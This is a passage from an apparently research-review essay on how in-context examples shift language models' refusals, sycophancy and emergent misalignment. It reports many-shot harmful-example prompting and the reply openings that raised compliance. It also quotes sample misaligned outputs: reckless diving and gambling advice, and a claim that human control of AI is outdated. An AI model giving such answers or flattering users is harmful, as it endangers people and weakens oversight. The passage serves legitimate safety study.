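Compliance was lowest, and nearly equal, when the harmful examples came in the middle or first. In the middle, they were separated from the test request by 16 harmless examples, and when they came first, by 32. The extra 16 made almost no difference, so the last few exchanges seem to have most of the influence. The experiment can't show whether late harmful examples raise compliance or late harmless ones lower it, because moving one kind to the end moves the other away from it.

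Researchers had already found this recency bias with labels, and here it affects how readily a model refuses. It has exceptions. When only a quarter of the examples were harmful, Llama complied slightly more often when they came first (19.7%) than when the order was random (15.8%). When three quarters were harmful, Gemma complied more often when harmful and harmless examples alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%). This may be because the harmless examples ran out first, so the alternating order also ended in a run of harmful ones.

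Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied where such a bias might come from in a much simpler task, labelling sentences with invented words. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, about two dozen attention heads lowered the score of whichever label had appeared last. Disabling these heads made the models biased towards that label. A bias towards the latest example may therefore be part of how models process demonstrations, which other components partly suppress. Nobody has shown that the same heads affect refusals.

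The order also affects how to interpret the dilution result, because the harmful examples in the regression data always came last, next to the test request. Adding harmless examples therefore did not move the harmful ones further from the request. The harmless examples that made Llama and Gemma more careful were at the start of the prompt, where examples generally have the least influence.

Dai and Patel ask whether developers could use harmless examples as a defence. Their own results are discouraging. The harmless examples had no measurable effect on OLMo and slightly raised compliance in GPT-OSS-20B, and they would be weakest when placed before a long run of harmful examples. Anil and colleagues put their 20 refusals in that position, and recency may be one reason the refusals helped so little.

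### Copying the format without complying

To test format copying, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated reply with either the neutral "Answer:" or the agreeable "Sure I can help with that!". They then counted how often each model opened its own reply the same way, separately for compliant replies and refusals.

Llama copied the neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals and the agreeable one in 51.5%, which means it offered to help before declining in about half of the latter refusals. The separation between copying the opening and complying is clearest in prompts where only a quarter of the examples were harmful. Llama copied "Answer:" about as often in these prompts as in others, even though they brought its compliance below the rate without examples.

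Gemma did the reverse. The mixed examples raised its compliance by 34 to 42 points, depending on the share of harmful examples, but it copied the neutral opening in less than 3% of replies. It used the agreeable opening in 52.1% of replies where it complied and 0.1% of replies where it refused. OLMo fell in between, and GPT-OSS-20B mostly gave a standard refusal without any of the format from the examples.

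Dai and Patel infer that refusal in Gemma overrides everything the examples have taught it, while Llama treats format and compliance as separate decisions. They may be right, but their test is biased toward this conclusion because the demonstrated format comes at the start of the reply, where a stock refusal has its own fixed wording. Testing a format at the end of the reply, like the shop's name in the customer-service example, would show whether Gemma discards the demonstrated format when it refuses or only starts its refusals in a fixed way.

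The agreeable opening also raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. The researchers suggest that the phrase makes Gemma suspicious or disrupts its usual wording of compliant answers. Because the same phrase had opposite effects in different models, results from one model do not reliably predict results in another.

### Refusal and harm

All of these compliance rates depend on how the WildGuard classifier identifies refusals. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the classifier, treats refusal and harm separately because a model can comply with a request without producing anything dangerous. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. On human-labelled replies to harmful prompts, the classifier scored 94.0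 out of 100 for detecting refusals and 75.4 for detecting harmful replies, so refusal was easier to measure than harm.

Even a small classification error rate could distort the comparisons if it varies with the examples in the prompt. Rao and colleagues say replies that mix refusal and compliance remain hard to classify. Llama's refusals that open with an offer of help are mixed in this way, so its compliance rates with the agreeable opening may be less reliable than the rest.

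A more serious gap is that nobody measured how useful the compliant replies would be to someone with bad intentions. Vague or confused answers also count as compliance, and a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B might give more of them after dozens of long harmful examples. Compliance would then rise faster than harm. Scoring the same replies for harmful content would show how much the two differ.

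## Examples of flattery and agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. It looks more harmless than an insult or a dangerous instruction, so an author can more easily put it in a prompt without noticing. Suppose a tutoring company writes a prompt with three examples of feedback on student essays. One essay has no argument, one contradicts itself and one gets its main dates wrong, but the sample feedback calls all three excellent. A model could infer that it should praise essays, or that it should tell users whatever will please them. Either rule would lead it to praise a fourth weak essay, but only the second would lead it to agree when a student asks it to confirm that 7 times 8 is 54.

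*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates the two behaviours in this example. In sycophantic praise, a model flatters the user whether or not the user is right, while in sycophantic agreement, it repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. Examples containing flattery might teach a model to praise users without teaching it to agree with their false claims.

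Models agree with users' false opinions even when the prompt contains no examples. Measuring the effect of sycophantic examples therefore requires keeping the user's messages the same and changing only the assistant's answers. Published experiments that do this are hard to find. Most of the relevant evidence comes from conversations, which mix the assistant's earlier answers with information about the user.

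### A user's opinion without any examples

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured the effect of an opinion alone on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. The models often switched to that answer when the user made the claim. They also switched when the prompt credited the claim to another source, and far more often if that source sounded credible, such as an expert or a reference work. An unsupported claim had somewhat more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

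The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, but this made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to a user's claim as evidence. Training that rewards models for winning approval could still have created the habit, which might then persist even when the user won't see the answer.

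This finding complicates any test of sycophantic examples. If an assistant has already replied "You're right, it's 54", the prompt contains a second statement in favour of 54. A model might repeat the error because it counts that statement as evidence, without having learned to please users in general.

### Supportive and critical assistants

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making the needed comparison. The researchers used language models to write short conversations in which a user holds a misconception about science, medicine or morality. The assistant supports the user in some conversations and pushes back in others. The researchers then asked a model a question on which the misconception favours a wrong answer. The table shows how often the model switched to that answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly without the conversation.

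| Earlier conversation | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| User wrong, assistant supportive | 2.8% | 15.5% |
| User wrong, assistant given no special stance | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| User wrong, assistant critical | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| User wrong but accepts the assistant's criticism | 0.8% | 0.9% |

On moral questions, the model switched almost three times as often after a supportive assistant as after a critical one. It switched nearly as often after an assistant with no special stance as after the critical one, so most of the gap seems to come from the added support. The rate also depended on the user's words, falling to 0.9% when the user accepted the correction.

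The supportive replies concerned the same misconception as the final question, so the test is like asking the tutoring assistant again about one of the three essays. The model may only have been staying consistent with the assistant's earlier replies. A question on a new subject would show whether it had picked up a broader disposition. The user's messages also differed between the two versions, because the simulated user was responding to a different assistant in each.

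Bensal and colleagues also tested commercial memory systems, which condense past conversations into notes for later use. With one system, Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was between 41% and 44% whether the assistant had been supportive, critical or neither. Mem0 extracts its notes mainly from what the user says, so the assistant's replies could do little to influence the answer. A short record of the user's opinion produced far more sycophancy than the full conversation did.

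### One sycophantic answer after another

A model's earlier answers stay in the conversation and can act as examples for its next answer. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. In one set of conversations, the user suggested a wrong answer to each question. The researchers identified sycophantic replies by typical phrases and counted how often one such reply followed another.

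After a sycophantic reply, the next was sycophantic 25% of the time. After any other reply, the figure was 11%. The researchers summarise the dependence with a single number, the trace:

trace = *P*(S|S) + *P*(N|N) = 1 + *P*(S|S) − *P*(S|N)

Here *P*(S|N) is the probability of a sycophantic reply after a non-sycophantic one, and the other terms are defined the same way. If the previous reply makes no difference, the trace is 1. For these conversations it was 1.14, compared with almost 1.6 for refusals of harmful requests. If each reply depended only on the one before it, the 14-point difference would shrink to 0.14², or about 2 points, one reply later, so one sycophantic answer would have little lasting influence.

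Even the 14 points may overstate the effect, because the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other. Questions that tend to draw sycophantic replies would often follow one another, so those replies would cluster even if the model ignored its earlier answers. The carry-over faded when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, but this is consistent with either explanation. Replacing a sycophantic reply with an honest one before asking the next question would help to tell the two explanations apart.

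Simhi and colleagues also averaged a model's internal activations at the start of its sycophantic replies and measured the angle between that average and the one for its other replies. They did the same for refusals and factual errors. Behaviours with wider angles tended to persist more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 over 18 combinations of model and dataset. But only six of these involve sycophancy. Refusals had both the widest angles and the strongest persistence, so they may account for much of the correlation.

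### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied longer and more natural prompts. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini the questions they would normally ask a language model. They averaged 90 queries each, or about 34,000 tokens including the replies. The researchers then placed each student's conversation before new questions and gave these prompts to several models. The contexts are ordinary conversations rather than demonstrations chosen for their flattery, and they also contain information about the student.

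The study measured two kinds of sycophancy. For agreement sycophancy, the researchers adapted ten requests for advice from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample.

The researchers also condensed each conversation into a memory profile of the student and gave it to the models with an instruction to personalise the answer. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, from each kind of context.

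| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the five models, a description of the user had a much larger effect than the full record of the assistant's earlier replies, so imitation of those replies is unlikely to be the main cause. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may have mattered more than the information about the student.

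As a control, the researchers used unrelated conversations of the same length, which ChatGPT had written about factual subjects and writing tasks. Agreement sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. These conversations contained no information about the user, so knowledge of the user can't explain the increase. The models may have picked up an accommodating manner from the assistant's replies, or a long prompt may have made them less careful. The Llama figure deserves extra caution because its answers were gibberish with 55% of the unrelated contexts, and the researchers had to exclude those.

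The second measure, perspective sycophancy, is how much an answer reflects the user's political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each suggested US government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation in the prompt. The students rated how closely each answer matched their views on a scale from 1 to 4. They also rated how accurately the model could describe their politics, from −2 for very inaccurate to +2 for very accurate, with 0 if it made no guess.

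Conversation alone did not significantly change how closely the answers matched the user's politics. But each extra point of accuracy in inferring those politics raised the match by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A model needs information about a user's politics to reflect them, whereas it can excuse bad behaviour without any information about the person.

### Separating the user from the conversation

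In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separately varied the information about the user and the surrounding conversation. They wrote 3,298 messages, each from a particular fictional user and designed to draw undue agreement from a model. They measured how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

A one-paragraph profile of the right user, placed just before the message, raised this rate by 6.97 points, while a profile of a different user changed it little. The right profile made all 14 models more agreeable, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Putting 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions between the profile and the message cut the profile's average effect to 3.87 points. Dai and Patel's harmful examples also had less influence when they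 were further from the final request.

A long conversation with a fictional user, without a profile, raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points. The rate rose even when the final message came from a different user, so the increase can't depend entirely on knowing the final user's views. The assistant's replies might have set an example of agreeableness, or the user's personal messages might have made support seem called for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not vary the replies while keeping the user's messages fixed, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

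The science and coding conversation, used alone, lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Unrelated text raised agreement in three of the models Jain and colleagues tested. The two experiments used different text, different measures and mostly different models, but together they suggest that longer prompts don't always make models more sycophantic.

### Examples of disagreement

If examples of sycophantic answers can make a model more sycophantic, examples of polite disagreement might make it less so. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, as a comparison for a method that changes a model's internal activations. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some prompts contained examples of a model resisting a user's mistaken view, and others showed a model honestly agreeing with a user. The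 table shows the share of sycophantic answers on two of their tests, one about feedback and one about factual claims on language tasks.

| Test and model | No examples | 3 of disagreement | 8 of disagreement | 8 of honest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, Gemma 2 | 56.9% | 38.8% | 56.9% | 38.8% |
| Feedback, Qwen 2.5 | 81.9% | 44.0% | 31.9% | 20.7% |
| Feedback, Llama 3.1 | 86.8% | 72.8% | 80.7% | 62.3% |
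| Claims, Gemma 2 | 74.4% | 43.9% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Claims, Qwen 2.5 | 45.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Claims, Llama 3.1 | 53.1% | 66.7% | 65.4% | 50.6% |

Three examples of disagreement reduced sycophancy in all three models on the feedback test, but made Qwen and Llama more sycophantic on the claims test. The paper reports that prompting with examples reduced sycophancy by 13.4 points on average, but that figure uses the setting that worked best for each model and test, which a developer could not know in advance.

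Eight examples of honest agreement did at least as well as eight examples of disagreement in every row. The models therefore can't simply have copied how often the assistant in the examples agreed. They may have learned to judge the claim itself, or the examples may have made the task clearer.

Some of the figures look unreliable. On both tests, Gemma's results with eight examples of disagreement are identical to its results with none, which might be a coincidence or an error. Qwen started out giving sycophantic answers to 81.9% of the feedback questions here, but to only 43.1% in the unaltered runs that served as a baseline for another method. Part of its large improvement may come from this unusually high starting rate.

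A lower rate of sycophancy can also mean that a model resists correction in general. Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to the user, then checked how often they accepted the user's claims when these came instead from a source described as reliable. Half the claims were correct answers to questions the models had got wrong. The instructions also made the models less likely to follow the reliable source, and in the four commercial models the reductions in deference to the user and to the source had a correlation of 0.87. Examples of disagreement could have the same side effect, and a test in which the user is always wrong would not detect it.

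## Bad advice in one field, misaligned answers in others

Bensal and colleagues asked about the same misconception their conversations had covered. Tests for emergent misalignment instead use questions about an unrelated subject, and the first ones used fine-tuning rather than prompts.

### From fine-tuning to the prompt

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not warn them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, recounts that the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the new training data contained none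 of this.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also caused broad misalignment, so the effect does not require code. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Betley's team also tried putting the insecure code in the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o showed no emergent misalignment even with 256 of these examples. Because the experiment covered only one model and one kind of example, it left open whether a prompt can do what fine-tuning does. Afonin and colleagues changed both the model and the kind of example.

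### Sixteen pieces of bad advice

The researchers tested 11 models from the Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen families. In the main experiment, the user's first message contained 16 demonstrations of bad advice, all from one field (medicine, finance or extreme sports). In one demonstration, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education and the assistant recommends cryptocurrency instead.

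The test used 48 open questions from Betley's team, such as what is worst about humans and whether humans should always control AI. The researchers removed the questions closest to the field of the examples in the prompt: four for finance, seven for medicine and two for sports. GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

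The table gives the share of misaligned answers for nine of the models, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column comes from a second experiment that used false answers to trivia questions as the examples.

| Model | After bad advice | After false trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% (17.3 to 25.5) | 24.2% (19.7 to 28.6) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% (11.5 to 13.4) | 15.9% (12.2 to 19.5) |
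| Grok 4 | 6.4% (4.4 to 8.4) | 7.7% (5.1 to 10.2) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% (4.6 to 8.1) | 4.5% (2.6 to 6.4) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% (1.1 to 2.1) | 3.8% (2.1 to 5.6) |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% (0.8 to 1.4) | 1.3% (0.3 to 2.4) |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% (−0.1 to 1.1) | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.4) |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0% | 4.5% (2.5 to 6.5) |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

The researchers found only one borderline case when the prompt contained no examples, so the examples caused nearly all of the misaligned answers. Gemini 3 Pro gave a misaligned answer about once in five attempts, while several Qwen and Kimi models almost never did.

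Some answers were reckless, and others were hostile or domineering. After examples of bad sports advice, Qwen3 Max suggested another drink for a hangover. After examples of bad medical advice, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that human control of AI was an outdated belief and that people should move into a supportive role.

The judge, GPT-4o, probably missed many misaligned answers. Two of the researchers rated 136 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o flagged 17 of the 26 that one of them considered misaligned and 16 of the 27 that the other did. It flagged at most one answer that a rater considered acceptable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise judge prompts that begin with a worry that the model might be harmful, because the wording could bias the judge. This prompt began that way, but GPT-4o was still too lenient in this sample.

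Gupta and colleagues also rescored one set of answers, mostly to see how much the choice of judge matters. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether an answer exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Differences in scoring cannot explain the gap between Gemini and Qwen in the table, because the same judge scored both.

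The intervals are probably too narrow. Those for false trivia are about as wide as they would be for 350 to 460 independent answers, but the models answered the same few dozen questions repeatedly. Such intervals show how much the rates might vary if the researchers asked those questions again, not how much they might vary with new questions. Liu and colleagues allowed for this repetition when they measured a 30-point gap in a similar experiment. Their interval ran from about 20 to 41 points, roughly three times as wide as if all their answers had been independent.

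### How far the bad advice spreads

Removing two questions about scuba diving still leaves some that are related to extreme sports. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash received 256 pieces of bad sports advice and then a question about repairing the roof of a three-storey building. Its answer dismissed harnesses and scaffolding as overkill. Roof repair is a new subject, but the answer is still careless about physical danger.

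Fine-tuned models also tend to do worst on questions close to the training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on wrong career advice and tested it on 44 questions. The model generally gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, and less often to questions about its outlook or everyday relationships.

Liu and colleagues applied a stricter test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, using eight demonstrations instead of 16. After demonstrations of risky financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time on the full set of questions and 28.6% of the time on the 35 unrelated ones. After bad advice on extreme sports, the rates were 32.3% and 31.4%. In one case, the model told a person who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family back home.

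This is stronger evidence of a broad disposition than the original experiment provides, at least for Gemini. The field of the examples still mattered. In a smaller test with one set of examples per field, bad medical advice led to misaligned answers 4.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for finance and 27.0% for sports.

### False trivia, conspiracies and bad logic

The trivia in Afonin and colleagues' second experiment came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers removed 20 questions where a false answer might do harm, such as one about curing insomnia. In a typical remaining example, the assistant claims that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. Sixteen such answers affected Gemini 3 Pro about as much as bad advice did, and sometimes two were enough to produce a misaligned answer. After reading the claim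 about bulls and another about the human brain, Gemini told a user who needed money quickly to gamble their savings at a casino.

Harmless examples can lead a model to give harmful answers even if it has learned nothing about harm. The model may have learned only to answer incorrectly, in which case it would score badly whenever an incorrect answer was dangerous. For example, harmless wrong answers about bullfighting could lead it to give wrong answers about diving, which could kill someone. This explanation can't cover examples that are both harmless and true, such as the facts about Hitler in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*.

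The kind of falsehood also mattered. The researchers compared bad advice with conspiracy theories and with logical falsehoods, such as the claim that not all positive numbers are positive.

| Model | Logical falsehoods | Conspiracies | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.1% | 32.6% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 12.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 4.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

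Conspiracy theories had the largest effect in all four models. Afonin and colleagues suggest that incorrect or malicious examples may be worse than irrational ones, though they warn that these categories overlap. Another possibility is that a conspiracy theory reveals more about the speaker than a false statement about numbers does, and suggests the kind of person who would also give strange answers about politics or AI. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

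### Mixing true answers with false ones

Prompts rarely contain only wrong examples, so the researchers replaced some of the false trivia answers with correct ones. The table shows how the misalignment rate changed with the share of false examples.

| Model | 12.5% false | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
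| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 3.8% |

If each false example contributed equally, Gemini's rate would be about 18% when three quarters of the examples were false and 12% when half were. The actual rates were 7.9% and 1.6%. Including correct answers therefore lowered the rate more than proportionally, perhaps because they contradicted the rule that every answer should be wrong. Grok 4's rate was closer to proportional, falling to 6.4% and then 2.5%, compared with an expected 6% and 4% or so.

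Dai and Patel found a similar dilution when they added harmless examples to harmful ones, but only in some models. Here, correct trivia helped in all four models. Correct answers directly contradict the lesson of the false ones, whereas ordinary helpful conversations don't show whether to refuse a harmful request.

Afonin and colleagues accept that using only bad examples probably overstates the practical risk. They add that even if only 0.1% of answers were misaligned, many people could be affected, since Gemini reportedly has up to 750 million monthly users. This is true only if enough of their prompts contain a similar share of wrong examples, and nobody measured whether they do.

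### More examples, larger models and reasoning

The researchers report that misalignment generally increased with the number of examples, which reached 1,024 in some prompts. Liu and colleagues found that it decreased in Gemini 3.1 Pro when the examples gave risky financial advice. With two examples, 40.6% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned. The share was 39.7% with eight examples, 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64. The model also refused more often as the prompt grew.

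A long series of reckless answers may make it easier for a model to detect that something is wrong. This test used only one set of examples, so the decline could also have come from those particular examples or the length of the prompt. Either way, the steady rise that Anil and colleagues saw with insults does not hold for every kind of bad example.

The effect of model size is also less clear than the abstract of Afonin and colleagues suggests, and a model's family made more difference. They say that larger models are typically more susceptible. Gemini 3 Pro was worse than Gemini 3 Flash, but Google does not disclose the size of either. The Kimi K2 models have a trillion parameters and Qwen3 Max reportedly has more, yet none of them exceeded 4%. On trivia, Qwen3 Max did better than the much smaller Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking.

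Reasoning, in which a model works through a question in writing before it answers, did not prevent misaligned answers. Two of the models could run with or without reasoning, and both had slightly higher misalignment rates with it after false trivia, though the intervals overlapped. The differences between separate versions of a model were clearer. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 Next 80B gave no misaligned answers after false trivia, while its reasoning version gave them 4.5% of the time. These versions had different training, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

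Liu and colleagues tested whether the effect extended to other developers' models. Risky financial advice led Grok 4.1 to give misaligned answers 10.9% of the time. It did so 1.6% of the time in Kimi K2.5, but false beliefs raised that model's rate to 6.2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers.

The zeros come from small screening tests with 32 answers per condition. If a model's true rate were 9%, it would have about a 5% chance of giving no misaligned answers in 32 independent attempts. A Gemini-sized effect is therefore very unlikely in these three models, but the tests could easily have missed a rate as low as Kimi's. In several open Qwen and Mistral models, even 128 examples of bad advice produced little misalignment. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

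### Why insecure code did not have this effect

Afonin and colleagues also tried 64 examples of insecure code on two Gemini 2.5 models and two Qwen3 models. None of the models gave a misaligned answer, although the same number of bad-advice examples produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 17%. The earlier failure with GPT-4o therefore probably had more to do with the code than with the model.

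The researchers suspect a mismatch between the examples and the questions. After a series of programming tasks, a model may keep writing code, which gives it little chance to express a harmful opinion. When a user asked Qwen3 Max for help with a hangover, for example, it replied with the beginning of a web application.

Evidence from fine-tuning supports this explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training data to change its format but not its meaning. For instance, they turned bad medical advice into programming exercises and insecure code into advice about programming. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower in models trained on the code format than in models trained on the advice format.

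Dubiński and colleagues changed the format of the test instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25.0% when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string. Insecure code in a prompt might also cause misalignment that appears mainly in answers formatted as code, which Afonin and colleagues could have missed because they asked for ordinary text.

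### A conflict between safety and following the context

The researchers considered two explanations for the misaligned answers. The examples might lead a model to stop classing reckless advice as harmful, or the model might still recognise the harm but give the answer anyway to match the examples. The researchers favour the second explanation, which they describe as a conflict between safety and following the context.

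Their main evidence is 264 reasoning traces, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. All of these traces led to misaligned answers, and 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. After the researchers removed common words, "pattern" was the second most frequent word, behind "advice".

In one trace, Gemini 3 Pro was answering an untrained diver who planned to dive alone in the ocean. It noted that it could either continue a series of false answers or give safe advice, and concluded that "safety warnings would break the pattern". It then told the diver that nothing bad would happen. In another attempt at the same question, it chose to give safe advice and listed the ways the dive could be fatal.

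These examples show that the model could represent the danger and still give the dangerous answer. The 67% figure is weaker evidence, because a model might call the examples "reckless" without judging its own answer, and a third of the traces contained none of these words. The researchers also didn't report how often the words appeared before safe answers. If they were just as common there, they would not help explain the dangerous answers. As with the coding agents' explanations, the model's written reasoning may also leave out what actually produced its answer.

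The researchers then added a short instruction to the prompt, telling the model to prioritise either safety or the context. They report that the safety instruction reduced misalignment and the context instruction increased it, which fits their explanation. But telling Grok 4 to prioritise the context did not raise its rate of misalignment. For Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, the rate without an instruction is 3.4% in the paper's charts but 4.5% in its tables. The rate is low enough that even this small difference affects the apparent size of each instruction's effect.

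Even a perfect result would support the explanation only modestly, because almost any account of in-context learning predicts that a model will follow the examples more closely when told to. The safety instruction is more useful as an easy precaution than as a test of the cause.

### Whether the model is only doing what it was asked

A user who writes 16 wrong answers and leaves space for a seventeenth seems to want another wrong answer. A model that provides one may be following an implied request rather than showing bad character. In the trace about the diver, Gemini described the prompt as a test of whether it would endorse misinformation. Gupta and colleagues name instruction following and role-play among the simpler explanations that researchers studying human-like misalignment often fail to rule out.

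Liu and colleagues provide the best test of this objection. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of financial advice but changed how the prompt presented them.

| Presentation of the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
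| Record of an assistant's earlier replies | 3.9% |
| The same record, with an instruction to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same kind of instruction | 68.0% |

Reading bad advice had almost no effect unless the prompt also invited the model to imitate it. When the researchers replaced the bad advice with safe advice of the same length and still asked the model to follow it, none of its answers were misaligned, so the invitation alone did not cause the misalignment.

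The objection also explains why it matters that Afonin and colleagues put every example in a single user message, a limitation they acknowledge. The model could tell that the user had supplied the examples. In a real conversation, the bad answers would appear as the assistant's own earlier replies. Liu and colleagues tested this with genuine conversation histories and found misalignment rates of at most 4.8% in Gemini and zero in Grok. When they added an instruction to continue in the same way, the rates rose to about 50% in Gemini and between 19% and 35% in Grok, depending on the field.

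An implied request for wrong answers does not explain everything. Obviously false statements about logic should signal that request most clearly, but they had less effect than conspiracies. This is not decisive, because a model could instead have inferred a narrow rule about logic questions. An implied request also does not by itself explain why models differed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 presumably could have recognised the same request, but they gave no misaligned answers in the small screens.

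Fine-tuning experiments suggest that a request can change what a model learns from bad behaviour. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, Betley's team found no emergent misalignment. Writing bad code is consistent with being a helpful assistant if someone asks for it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method. They added explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and the models learned less of it.

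Later results make this less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data was significantly misaligned, but only when the test questions contained cues from that data. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that models trained this way behaved well by default but became misaligned when a system prompt described them as evil. The request seems to have limited when the misalignment appeared without removing it.

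When a prompt contains examples of bad advice, the person in each example sincerely wants good advice, while the prompt's author appears to want more bad advice. A model could learn from the person's request that it is an assistant who betrays people, or from the author's that it should do as the author wishes. A sentence explaining why the examples are wrong, followed by a clearly sincere question, would help to distinguish these two lessons.

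### Evidence about character

Even fine-tuned models don't always behave as if they had acquired a single bad character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on six kinds of harmful data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Some versions that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others identified themselves as aligned AI systems.

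Li and colleagues argue against explaining emergent misalignment as a switch to an evil persona. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activations, and found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less evil the farther away the question was. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A general change of persona should affect answers to distant questions as well.

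Li and colleagues also tried eight demonstrations of openly evil answers on four models. The correlation with distance then averaged 0.43, but ranged from about zero to 0.77. An instruction to be evil gave an average correlation close to zero. They conclude that fine-tuning and prompting change a model in fundamentally different ways.

The comparison is less informative about prompts than it looks. The fine-tuned models had learned from insecure code, so distance from that code is relevant to their answers. The prompted models had never seen the code, so there is little reason to expect the same distance to affect theirs. Measuring distance from the eight demonstrations would be a fairer test. The demonstrations were also openly evil answers to general questions, not bad advice in a narrow field, so the experiment neither repeats nor refutes the one by Afonin and colleagues.

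### The person who receives the answer

The model's motive matters less to someone who follows its advice. A person who writes the examples and also asks the final question may want a wrong answer. But a company's software could choose the examples, and a customer who never sees them could ask the question. A diver who followed a wrong answer would be in danger whether the model was malicious or was continuing a pattern that someone else had set.

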